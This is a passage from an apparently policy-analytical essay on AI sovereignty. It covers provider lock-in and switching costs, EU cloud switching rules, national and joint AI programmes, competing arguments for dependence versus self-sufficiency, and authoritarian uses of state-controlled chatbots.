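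The planning period matters as much as the number of services. A minister who looks only four years ahead, perhaps to the next election, would value the improvement at €14.2 million and would not switch even 10 services. Over ten years, the improvement would be worth €30.9 million, enough to justify switching 20 services if the rival system kept its advantage that long.

The example also assumes that the ministry can put a price on values. Engineers can estimate the cost of rewriting an application, but they have no similar estimate for the effect of a tutor giving pupils a foreign account of their history. A ministry that counts only what it can price will therefore tend to stay with its provider too long.

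Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, show that lock-in can also weaken a customer's supervision of its provider. In their mathematical model, a customer can monitor an AI system for harm, but monitoring pays off only if the customer can do something about what it finds:

effective recourse = recourse without lock-in / (1 + switching cost)

On an abstract scale of switching cost, a value of 9 leaves the customer with a tenth of the recourse it would have without lock-in, so the customer monitors less. The provider expects this and puts less effort into preventing harm, though it still produces the documents it needs to win the contract.

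In one illustrative example, the probability of harm is 37 per cent when the switching cost is 9 and 27 per cent when it is 1. Adding strong independent audits to the lower switching cost reduces the probability to zero. The model uses assumed values, not data, and concerns harm in general, but the same reasoning applies to a ministry that tests its tutor's answers about history. The ministry will find it hard to justify paying for another test if it can't act on a bad result.

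### Sovereignty products from the same suppliers

Governments can now buy products marketed as ways to reduce their dependence. In July 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues, of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, published a survey of this market. They examined the main "sovereignty" programmes of five American companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. They relied mainly on official announcements, supplemented by press reports, and counted only projects that companies or their partners had described in the relevant terms. A building full of Nvidia chips, for example, counted only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory", Nvidia's name for a ready-made AI computing centre. They reviewed smaller companies around the world less systematically.

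By June 2026, researchers had found Nvidia AI factories, finished or under way, in 25 countries, and 18 national initiatives under OpenAI for Countries. About half of those initiatives involved Stargate data centres, and six were only about education. The counts rest largely on announcements, so they are better evidence of what companies have offered than of what is running. The Stargate UK project, for example, was shelved.

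Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them. An AI factory can put computing under the control of a national telecoms operator, but switching later to AMD or Intel chips could require extensive code changes. OpenAI's national programmes keep the underlying model closed to the customer. The smaller firms also depended on foreign suppliers for chips, cloud services or models. The strongest rivals to the five American companies are mostly American too, so a country that switches between them is still exposed to American export controls.

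The Stanford institute discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, four of the five companies in the survey. James Landay, one of the authors, is also a consultant to Google. He and his coauthors say they worked independently and had full control of the findings. Their main conclusion is unflattering to the donors, which makes it more credible. Their advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers is more convenient for the donors, so it needs support from other sources. The survey shows that lock-in is likely but not how strong it is, because it doesn't estimate what leaving any of these products would cost.

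### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare the sale of sovereign AI with the oil industry in the Middle East. In the twentieth century, American and European companies obtained exclusive rights to land there through concession agreements. Producing countries later nationalised the industry, but they still depended on foreign expertise.

One reason was that local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad. British oil companies ran training programmes to make workers more productive, not to produce experts who could run the industry. In the 1970s new kinds of contract gave producing countries more authority on paper, but without the capacity to examine what the companies were doing, they risked having only "token authority".

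AI companies also train their customers. Yew and colleagues mention Nvidia's courses for Saudi government scientists and the school programmes of OpenAI in Estonia and xAI in El Salvador. The content of the training matters more than the number of people trained. A teacher who learns to test any AI tutor against the curriculum can help the ministry replace ChatGPT, whereas learning to write prompts for ChatGPT makes a teacher better at using that product.

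After its nationalisation, the Saudi oil company Aramco began to score suppliers on their contribution to the country, including local training, research and salaries. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments could assess AI companies in a similar way, and distinguish training in one supplier's tools from training in skills that work with any supplier.

The comparison with oil is imperfect. Oil companies wanted a resource that lay under the host country's land, while AI companies arrive with something to sell. Lock-in is stronger with AI in one respect, because a government that took over an oil field at least had the oil, but one that took over a data centre would not get the next version of the model. It is weaker in another, because a government could download an open-weight model within days, far less time than it takes to build a refinery. The history therefore supports the claim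 that ownership without skills leaves a country dependent, but it doesn't show how locked in an education ministry is.

### The economist's reply

The economist Tera Allas thinks that people exaggerate the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, cites an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that is concentrated in a few suppliers. She describes four kinds of alternative:

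- A near-substitute. Madagascar grows about 80 per cent of the world's natural vanilla, but most vanilla flavour is already synthetic.
- Another way of making the same thing. Manufacturers can produce the white pigment titanium dioxide by two different processes, which can use different ores.
- Older technology. A driver without satellite navigation can use a paper map.
- Rebuilding from scratch, which may take years and cost a great deal.

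In the Estonian case, the ministry could buy another company's tutor, adapt an open-weight model, go back to textbooks for a while or train a national model. Allas argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree and resembles insurance. How much a country should buy depends on how likely the bad event is, how much damage it would do and what the protection costs.

Evidence from the AI market partly supports her. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes how DeepSeek R1 and a later Chinese model came close to the best American models of their time. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, cost about half as much per unit of text as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. If a large provider suddenly became unavailable, its customers would all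 look for a substitute at once, and some would have to wait.

Customers also don't always move when a cheaper substitute appears. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Over the next eighteen months, use of open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models grew too. Taboga thinks switching costs help protect the established companies, along with trust, distribution and the bundling of models with other products. The growth figures alone don't show how much each of these mattered, and some customers may simply have preferred the closed models.

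Allas is probably right that substitutes usually exist, but a locked-in customer may still be unable to afford one. In the invented example, the ministry with 20 services kept its existing system even though a better one was always available. Substitutes for AI systems also differ in their values. Synthetic vanilla tastes much like natural vanilla, but a substitute AI tutor that teaches fractions equally well may give pupils a different account of a war.

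### Keeping a way out

Tran uses "retained option value" to mean the practical room to change course after committing resources to a technology. The options include modifying the system, switching providers, replacing one component, returning to a simpler process, and ending the application while keeping the public service running. Tran treats this value as qualitative and does not try to calculate it.

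An option counts only if the institution could use it, given its budget, staff and deadlines. Tran therefore regards a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still have the necessary expertise as good evidence that it could. A list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to leave is weaker evidence. In one of Tran's hypothetical cases, a hospital committee can suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. In the other, moving to a new system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider complaints about the old one. Tran also warns that a domestic provider isn't necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one.

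Keeping options open costs money every year, so a ministry has to know which source of lock-in it is paying to reduce.

| Remedy | Technical integration | Data and records | Staff skills | Adaptation to defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Reduces it if each runs real services | Little effect | Reduces it | Can expose a default, because answers differ |
| Portable data | Little effect | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
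| Common interfaces | Reduces it | Little effect | Some effect, for engineers | No effect |
| Rehearsed switching | Finds hidden connections | Finds missing records | Reduces it | Can expose a default, if reviewers look for it |
| EU switching rules | Partly reduces it | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |

A ministry that uses several suppliers has less to move if one of them disappoints it. If the ministry in the example divided its 20 services equally between two providers, leaving one would cost €15 million instead of €25 million. But the better-suited system would then run only half of the services, so the benefit might be smaller too. The ministry would also have to test two models after every update, and it would lose any discount for buying in bulk.

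A common interface is a standard way for applications to send requests to a model, whichever company runs it. If it cut the cost per service from €1 million to €600,000, the ministry could switch all 20 services for €17 million, just under the value of the better system. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that organisations which write their own applications are less tied to an AI supplier than they would be to a supplier of finished software, because they keep the code and several companies offer comparable models. But even if the code is easy to move, the new model may behave differently. An application can send it the same question on the first day and get an answer that the curriculum does not allow.

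### What the EU's switching rules cover

The European Union's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to leave their provider. The provider can demand no more than two months' notice. It must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move. The customer can extend the move once and has at least another 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, the provider may not charge for the switch.

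The Act covers software sold as an online service as well as rented computing, as the law firm RPC explains. A school app that runs on a hosted chatbot would probably qualify, but the switching rules don't mention language models, so regulators or courts may have to decide. Three exceptions could matter a good deal for AI:

- Providers don't have to hand over trade secrets or other protected assets. This probably includes a fine-tuned version of a closed model, since releasing it would reveal the provider's own work.
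- Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must help the customer get equivalent results from the new service. Others must offer open interfaces or export the data in a machine-readable format. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks that they don't have to make the exported data work elsewhere.
- The ban on charges and some technical duties don't apply to a service whose main features are mostly custom-built for one customer. A government that persuades a provider to build it a very distinctive tutor could therefore lose some of its protection.

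The fees that the Act abolishes may also be a small part of the cost of switching. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists remaining costs, such as paying two providers during the move, reconnecting applications and rebuilding features that the new provider lacks. If transfer fees made up €500,000 of the €25 million in the example, the ministry would still have to pay €24.5 million after they were abolished. If a ministry keeps two providers permanently, they can still charge it the actual cost of moving data between them.

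The EU may loosen its switching rules. The proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, would exempt custom-made services other than infrastructure if the contract dates from before 12 September 2025, according to the law firm Maples Group. Greenberg Traurig notes that the amended text would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* offers standard clauses for cloud contracts, but providers can refuse them. A ministry outside the EU has to negotiate similar rights for itself.

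### Rehearsing a switch

Rehearsal is the only remedy here that can address all four sources of lock-in. The ministry could move a few schools to a second tutor for a month each year. Before that, it could run the export test that Nordqvist recommends to identify which files, permissions, connections and logs need separate attention. Engineers would find out which applications stop working, teachers would gain experience with a second system, and the ministry would learn the real cost of moving each service, which was an assumption in the example.

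A rehearsal reveals adapted defaults only if the ministry judges the second tutor fairly. Reviewers who compare its answers with the old tutor's tend to mark every difference as a mistake. They should instead mark answers from both tutors without knowing which is which, using a standard the ministry wrote before it bought either one. If the ministry has no such standard, it can ask people who don't use the tutor to draft one from the curriculum and the law.

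## How this differs from technological isolation

Technological isolation, or autarky, means refusing foreign AI systems and relying only on domestic ones. A ministry might choose it if it thinks exit terms and switching rehearsals protect it too little. Contracts, adapted open models and rehearsed switching are instead part of managed interdependence, in which a country accepts some foreign dependence but keeps the means to bargain, switch and set conditions.

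No country is fully isolated in AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews everything an AI system needs, from minerals and electricity to talent, and concludes that almost no country could supply it all. The United States imports nearly all its critical minerals and relies on Taiwan for advanced chips. China shut out Facebook, Google and Twitter and has its own platforms, but still uses American chip technology. Smaller countries therefore choose among partial strategies, which the table compares with full isolation.

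| Strategy | Values the country can set | What it pays | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Potentially all, if its laws reach the domestic provider's objectives | The whole cost of chips, data centres and models, and the loss of better foreign systems | Domestic provider; in practice, imported chips and minerals too |
| Domestic model for selected uses | Those of the chosen services, such as schools or courts | Tens of millions to a few billion dollars; often a weaker model in those services | Foreign chips, often a foreign base model, and foreign systems everywhere else |
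| Foreign systems under conditions | Whatever the provider's rules, the law or a contract allows | Subscriptions, testing and a reserve supplier; little lost capability while access lasts | Provider's updates and its home government |
| Systems shared among allies | Whatever the members agree on, plus any national adaptation | A share of the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading model | The other members, and American chips |

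A country can use its own AI systems for some purposes and foreign ones for others. Estonia could run its school tutor on an open model it had adapted, while its software companies continued to use Claude. Coding rarely involves questions about a country's customs or institutions, so the country would lose little say over values by leaving that work to a foreign provider.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a June workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that national plans may depend on distinguishing uses that need the most advanced models from those for which "good enough" AI will do. Governments often haven't settled which uses are which. A history tutor probably needs only "good enough" AI, while defending a power grid against hackers may need the most advanced models. If so, a weaker model is enough for some of the services where values matter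 most.

### A domestic provider has its own objectives

Isolation changes which government has legal authority over the provider, but the provider still sets the objective unless that government intervenes. A domestic video platform funded by advertising has the same reason as TikTok to rank videos by how long people are likely to watch. China had kept the big American platforms out for years, but it still needed rules against algorithms that lead users into addiction because Chinese companies had built such algorithms themselves.

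The United States has more leading AI companies than any other country, but it has had similar trouble. The Department of War could not get Anthropic to accept its terms, and the White House had to write ideological neutrality into federal contracts. Nothing suggests that the American government asked for the change that made Grok talk about South Africa.

Europe's hopes for a domestic provider rest mainly on the French company Mistral. According to French Tech Journal, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French lawmakers in May 2026 that the company had 1,000 employees and was aiming for revenue of €1 billion by the end of the year. To reach that target, Mistral has to please banks and manufacturers in many countries, and a French school that wants a particular account of the Algerian war is a small customer. French ownership also did not make the Mistral model that Bladon and Bent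 tested favour France, at least in English.

Public ownership would remove the sales target, but the training text would still influence the model. For example, Taiwan's national academy released the model that gave China's date for National Day.

Parliament can regulate a domestic provider with much less risk that it will leave the market, which is one large advantage for a government that wants to choose an AI system's values. But parliament still has to decide what to require, and somebody has to test whether the model complies.

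### What national programmes have cost and produced

India approved its IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) reviewed the mission's progress in November 2025. The government had ordered thousands of AI chips, including 3,850 graphics processors and 1,050 of Google's own chips in one tender. A separate translation programme, Bhashini, was collecting data in Indian languages, partly from volunteers. But India had not yet released a foundation model built entirely in India, and its developers had mostly fine-tuned or adapted existing systems.

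Nobody regularly published how much researchers used the new chips or what an hour on them cost, so it was hard to tell what the money had bought. Singh and Sengupta fear that chips and datasets will sit idle because India buys them separately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has since listed models from the start-up Sarvam AI and the state-backed BharatGen among India's domestic efforts. It adds that much of the country's cloud computing and model development still depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

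Saudi Arabia has gone further in hosting. Its data and AI authority runs a government cloud called Deem, which offers the Arabic model ALLaM alongside commercial software such as IBM's. The authority itself reports that Deem has saved more than 5 billion riyals (about $1.3 billion) on computing, but this figure doesn't show whether ALLaM's answers suit Saudi users.

G42, a state-aligned company in the United Arab Emirates, owns the physical infrastructure in its partnership with Microsoft, but Tanner and colleagues report that Microsoft controls operations and makes many of the governance and security decisions.

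Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, reports that Mistral Large 4 moved France into third place for AI model capability in October, behind the United States and China. Private investors paid for much of this progress. The French government announced €655 million of AI investment in June, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls derisory beside the hundreds of billions that Americans are spending. Mistral still needs American chips. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," its co-founder Timothée Lacroix said in an interview reported by Gerut (2026) in *‘Getting control where we can’*.

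Singapore's SEA-LION cost less than a twentieth of India's programme and still gave Southeast Asia models in its own languages. A government whose main concern is local language and values can therefore get useful models for a modest sum. The billions go mostly towards general capability and computing, yet all of these countries still depend on foreign chips.

### A formula for how open to be

Singh and Sengupta also offer a mathematical model of the choice between isolation and openness. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. They divide AI sovereignty into four pillars and score each from 0 to 1:

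- Data (D) covers who owns, governs and curates the data that AI systems learn from and use.
- Compute (C) covers chips, servers and national clouds.
- Models (M) covers control over large AI models.
- Norms (N) covers local languages, values and cultural priorities.

Spending on a pillar (x) raises its score, but each further sum adds less:

D(x_D) = 1 − e^(−a_D · x_D)

C(x_C) = 1 − e^(−a_C · x_C)

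N(x_N) = 1 − e^(−a_N · x_N)

The number a shows how well the country turns money into capacity. If the first billion dollars raises a score from 0 to 0.5, the next raises it to 0.75 and the one after that to 0.875. The score for models has an extra term, because a country needs both data and computing to train one:

M(x_M; D, C) = min{1, 1 − e^(−a_M · x_M) + θ · D(x_D) · C(x_C)}

Here θ measures how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. The sovereignty index is a weighted average of the four scores, with weights w that add up to 1:

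S(x) = w_D · D + w_C · C + w_M · M + w_N · N

Openness, O, runs from 0 for autarky to 1 for a highly networked country. It brings benefits G, such as shared research and better tools, which grow more slowly as openness rises. It also brings exposure P, which grows steadily:

G(O) = g · ln(1 + k · O)

P(O) = p · O

The numbers g and k set the size and shape of the benefit, and p is the cost of each extra unit of exposure. The planner then chooses spending and openness to make total welfare, W, as large as possible within a budget B:

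W = α · S(x) + (1 − α) · G(O) − λ · P(O), where x_D + x_C + x_M + x_N ≤ B

The weight α says how much sovereignty counts compared with the benefits of openness, and λ says how much the country minds risk. The best level of openness is the point where a little more of it brings as much benefit as harm:

O* = max{0, min[1, (1 − α) · g / (λ · p) − 1/k]}

Take an invented country that gives all four pillars equal weight. It scores 0.6 on data, 0.5 on compute and 0.4 on norms. Its spending on models alone would give 0.2, and θ is 0.5. Then:

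- M = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35
- S = 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.4) ≈ 0.46

For openness, suppose that g = 1, k = 4, p = 0.5, λ = 1 and α = 0.7. The formula gives 0.3 / 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.35, about a third of the way from autarky to full openness. Other governments could start from the same formula and reach very different policies:

| Assumption | Best openness |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.35 |
| Sovereignty counts for less (α = 0.5) | 0.75 |
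| Risk counts double (λ = 2) | 0.05 |
| Sovereignty counts for nearly everything (α = 0.9) | 0 |

### What the formula takes for granted

Singh and Sengupta conclude that "complete autarky or full openness is rarely the best option". The formula alone doesn't show this, because the result depends on parameter values that they do not estimate. In the example, any α of 0.875 or more makes autarky the best choice, and a minister alarmed by the American order of June 2026 could double λ and call near-isolation optimal.

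They come closest with a spending rule for India, under which a programme should expand only if its return in sovereignty exceeds the cost of public money divided by α. They take that cost from a 1987 study, which estimated it at between 1.54 and 2.17, and suggest an α of 0.7, so the threshold is between 2.2 and 3.1. But the sovereignty index has no natural unit, so officials can't tell whether a programme meets the threshold until someone decides how many rupees a hundredth of a point is worth.

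The index also lets compute make up for values. Suppose the invented country gives up on norms, so that N falls to 0, and raises compute to 0.9. Its model score rises to 0.47 and the index rises from 0.46 to 0.49. By this measure the country has become more sovereign, although its AI systems no longer reflect any of its own priorities. A government that cares about values could instead set a minimum for N that applies regardless of compute.

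The index doesn't account for openness. A country that downloads a foreign open-weight model and retrains it gets no credit under M for the head start, though Singapore and Taiwan built national models that way. The index also treats exposure as rising in a straight line, which keeps the mathematics simple but fits lock-in badly, since one more connected service can make leaving too expensive. Singh and Sengupta say a curve could replace the line.

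Their practical advice is easier to defend because a ministry can follow it without knowing α. They want India to match spending on data with booked chip time, prefer specialised models for health or farming over a single leading model, and put exit terms into contracts for foreign services.

### Different reasons for accepting dependence

Tanner and colleagues, in a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, start with economics. Many of the inputs to AI get cheaper with scale, and a few companies or countries control some of them. Countries that each try to build everything will duplicate one another's spending and may end up with idle data centres. Tanner and colleagues also fear that governments will use "sovereign AI" as a cover for protectionism or for controlling their own citizens.

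They suggest four questions about each input: whether losing it would hold up everything else, whether the government could improve its position within about three to five years, whether real alternatives exist, and whether the country can reduce the risk if it stays dependent. A lack of chips would be critical for Estonia's school tutor, but Estonia can't do much about chip manufacturing by 2031. It can do something about the model, because several companies offer one and a ministry can rehearse a switch. By these criteria, the ministry has more reason to spend on the model and its tests.

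Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to both institutions, and TSMC gives to Brookings. All five companies gain when countries keep buying from abroad. The report says that donations did not influence its findings. Readers can easily check its claims about chips and minerals against other sources.

In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) cares more about self-determination than technological isolation. Writing from a Brazilian law school for the Carnegie Endowment, he asks whether a state can still switch providers, impose conditions, adapt the technology and help make the rules. He wants governments to pay for public laboratories, datasets and computing, because a right to switch is of little use without alternatives. He also warns that a country remains passively dependent if it uses open models but lacks people who can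 alter or audit them.

Belli proposes a test for "sovereignty-washing", the sale of products that are sovereign only in name. A real sovereignty project should widen the country's independent choices, reduce lock-in and stay open without creating new weaknesses. A "national" chatbot built on a closed foreign model would probably fail the test if the government couldn't keep the fine-tuned version when it stopped using the provider.

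The Tony Blair Institute puts AI capability first. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, and that only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. They argue that a state has to trade off control over its systems, access to the best ones and coherence among its own policies. Their first recommendation is to secure access to the leading models. In the foreword, Tony Blair calls the failure to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

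This disagreement affects how much control a government would have over a model's values. Both sides would call their approach managed interdependence, but a government that follows the Blair Institute would accept some of a foreign model's defaults to get better performance, while one that follows Belli might choose a weaker model that it can change.

Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, an article for the website Lawfare, warns of what happens if many countries reject dependence. He expects self-sufficiency in every input, which he calls strong sovereignty, to feed an arms race in the following way:

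1. Governments justify the huge cost by pointing to national security.
2. Money and talent move to approved institutions with ties to the armed forces.
3. Research that used to cross borders becomes secret, and work on health or education gets what is left.
4. Other countries see this, feel threatened and do the same.

He proposes that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5 per cent, into independent funds for public-interest AI. He also wants agreements under which countries share technology by default and must justify withholding it.

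Frazier's argument is a forecast, and he offers little evidence that national AI programmes have crowded out civilian work. The argument is most plausible for large powers and for projects that try to match them. A Dutch-language model for schools is unlikely to alarm another country's military. Dependence on foreign models can also push countries into the race Frazier fears, since a government that loses access to a foreign model has a new reason to build its own.

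### The case for much greater self-sufficiency

The American order of June 2026 strengthened the opposite view. Leicht, a researcher at Carnegie, set it out most fully in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), within days of the cut-off. He argues from two premises: the most advanced AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States will not reliably share it. If both hold, a country either owns such a system or is at the mercy of those who do.

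Leicht's argument counters the Blair Institute's, because a government can't secure access that Washington may withdraw for domestic reasons. It also counters the argument of Tanner and colleagues, because Leicht doubts that economic interdependence restrains a president who acts on short-term concerns and barely considers the effect on allies. He sees little use in a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind. If the United States withholds its best models, a follower can't see what to copy, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper than developing similar ones.

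No middle power could afford a leading model alone, so Leicht proposes a joint project, with these approximate costs:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing and repurposed public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
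| Energy | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to write code at the start | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, which Leicht rounds to $500 billion over four years. He says he is no expert on chips and that his chip figures could be off by a lot. Although the project aims at self-sufficiency, it would begin by buying American chips. To protect that supply, its members would threaten to withhold things the American industry needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

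Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, makes a commercial case in an October essay called "Build or surrender". He says European companies pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year, according to *造，还是投降？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Unlike the basic protocols of the internet, AI models have owners, who can raise the price, restrict uses or withdraw a version. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees, saying "We need our own models" in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

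An essay published by the German research association Helmholtz argues against relying on foreign open models because developers decide with each release whether to publish the weights. It adds that there is no evidence yet that anyone can adapt an older open model to match the next generation.

Sceptics reply that money may not be enough. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* notes that Meta was set to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026 and was still failing to catch up. VUB, a university in Brussels, published a comment calling a competitive European model "simply impossible", mainly because the best models help improve themselves. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September that Europe could benefit enormously from AI without developing the most advanced technology itself.

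Ito (2026), who chairs the Japanese company Sakana AI, argues in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* that a government is harder to coerce if it can switch among many models. His argument works best if the suppliers fail independently. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. The chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 per cent if the causes are unrelated, but it may be close to 5 per cent if one government can cut off both with the same order. A country that wants this protection needs suppliers under different governments, and their models may have quite different values.

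Companies may give up a European model for a cheaper foreign one. One Mistral customer halved its costs by switching to the Chinese open models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, while keeping its hosting in Europe. Leicht concedes that his coalition might have to push its own companies to use the joint system even when American alternatives are available.

Leicht's argument is strongest for defence and cybersecurity, where being months behind could matter a great deal. It is much weaker for choosing the values of a school tutor, because a country can retrain a smaller open model for that purpose at a tiny fraction of the price. Leicht does not expect governments to take up his plan, and he thinks access deals remain the better option for now.

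### Projects among middle powers

Existing joint projects are much smaller than Leicht's. At a summit in November 2025, France, Germany and the European Commission launched an initiative to develop leading AI models, with first results due in 2026. By June, Leicht was citing it as a good idea that the Commission had watered down. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips, at an estimated cost of €20 billion. Leicht's project would need 3 million chips. Supporters of EuroStack, a proposal for shared European infrastructure, have called for about €300 billion over ten years.

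European plans for shared computing are further along than plans for a shared leading model. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced a coalition to secure computing in Europe, with up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. Leicht's project would need five or six gigawatts. 观察者网's *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (2026) reports that Mensch told EU leaders on 13 November that Europe now needed speed, money and strong coordination among its member states. Politico reported around the same time that the EU was shifting its emphasis from building the most advanced models to spreading existing ones through the economy.

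Europe has tried a joint project like this before. In 2005, France and Germany began work on Quaero, a search engine meant to rival Google. They disagreed, the Germans left to start their own project, Theseus, and both projects had ended by 2013. Stanford FSI expects similar problems with any group of middle powers building an alternative to the American and Chinese systems, and thinks Washington would have a reason to offer individual members separate deals. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders of such a group, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

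The members of a shared system would also have to agree on its answers. If Japan and South Korea both joined, they would have to settle whether the model calls the water between them the Sea of Japan or the East Sea. Japan still carries out executions and the EU opposes the death penalty, so a common rule on the subject would conflict with the position of one or the other.

The allies could avoid some of these arguments by training only the base model together, which is the expensive part, and leaving post-training to each country. The Thomson project suggests that changing the answers on contested subjects would add little to the cost. The allies would still have to agree on the base model's training text, which can have its own leanings.

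They would also need rules for leaving. Leicht wants a country that withdraws early to lose its investment, so that the United States can't easily tempt members away. That would help hold the project together, but it would also lock each member in with its allies. A member could protect itself by insisting on the right to keep a copy of the weights and keep adapting it after leaving.

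## Whose values a government would be choosing

A government that holds a model's weights can retrain it to give almost any answer. Whether people should accept its choice depends partly on who governs and how. Suppose Estonia's elected government wants a foreign AI tutor to teach the national curriculum, and an unelected ruler wants a foreign chatbot to leave out criticism of his government, which is similar to what unnamed sources described for the Emirati version of ChatGPT. Both could call this AI sovereignty, and engineers could use the same tools for both.

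### The claim from self-determination

The argument from self-determination is that people should not live under rules written by a foreign company they cannot vote out. Estonian voters, for example, can remove a government whose school policy they dislike, but not the OpenAI staff who approve the Model Spec. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) make this case for Denmark, arguing that leading providers design their models for use everywhere, without any one country's laws or democratic traditions in mind, and are therefore "fully accountable nowhere". Americans can't vote out OpenAI's staff either, but they elect the Congress that can regulate the company.

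One reply is that a chatbot's defaults aren't laws. People can disagree with a chatbot without being punished, just as they can with a foreign book, and an adult who dislikes one chatbot's values can use another. Pupils and benefit claimants often can't switch, so this reply is weakest for public services.

International law also recognises a right to self-determination. The two main UN human rights covenants, both from 1966, begin by giving this right to "all peoples" rather than to governments. A government that relies on the right therefore has to show that it speaks for its people, and the Estonian government can point to an election as evidence.

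### When national values are the ruler's values

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, has collected evidence on what authoritarian governments do with control over AI. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covers 72 countries with 89 per cent of the world's internet users. It warns that models developed under such governments may censor criticism and treat this as part of local culture. Its examples include:

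- Thailand's science agency released a model, Pathumma, trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Thai authorities heavily censor criticism of the monarchy.
- China and Vietnam require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects.
- Russia and Belarus plan to develop AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". Both governments use similar language to justify restricting access to the global internet.
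- Iran announced a national AI platform that should keep working even if the country were completely cut off from the global internet.

*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that an internet shutdown beginning in February 2026 kept most Iranians offline for about 88 days. The last design matters because, during another shutdown, a government chatbot could be the only one most of them can reach.

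Freedom House also worries about surveillance. It notes that American officials have scrutinised the Emirati company G42 over apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms, and that the Emirati government has a long record of monitoring human rights defenders. Keeping data at home may protect an Estonian pupil's questions from foreigners, but it could also help an authoritarian government read what its citizens ask.

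This evidence is stronger on how governments behave than on how their models answer. Freedom House mostly writes that state-backed AI "may" or "could" increase repression, and it gives no test results for Pathumma. A model that understands Thai customs would be useful to Thais even under a better government. The best measurements come from China, where Pan and Xu counted refusals and false answers. A model can have local knowledge and still censor it. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, written by the same people as the Freedom House report, describes an experiment by the research lab Gazzetta in which DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively.

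Most people live in countries that Freedom House doesn't rate Free. According to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Freedom House report* (2026), 21 per cent of the world's people live in countries rated Free, down from 46 per cent two decades ago. Much of that fall came in 2021, when Freedom House downgraded India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population. For internet freedom alone, the equivalent figure is 9.1 per cent of internet users, according to *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). The edition behind that figure covered only 38 countries, so it isn't comparable with earlier years' figures.

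Elections don't prevent every abuse. In May 2026, authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí used a law against AI-generated disinformation to detain two online journalists who had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Estonia had the freest internet in the 2026 ranking, so its ministry is an unusually easy case.

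### Roberts on control and legitimacy

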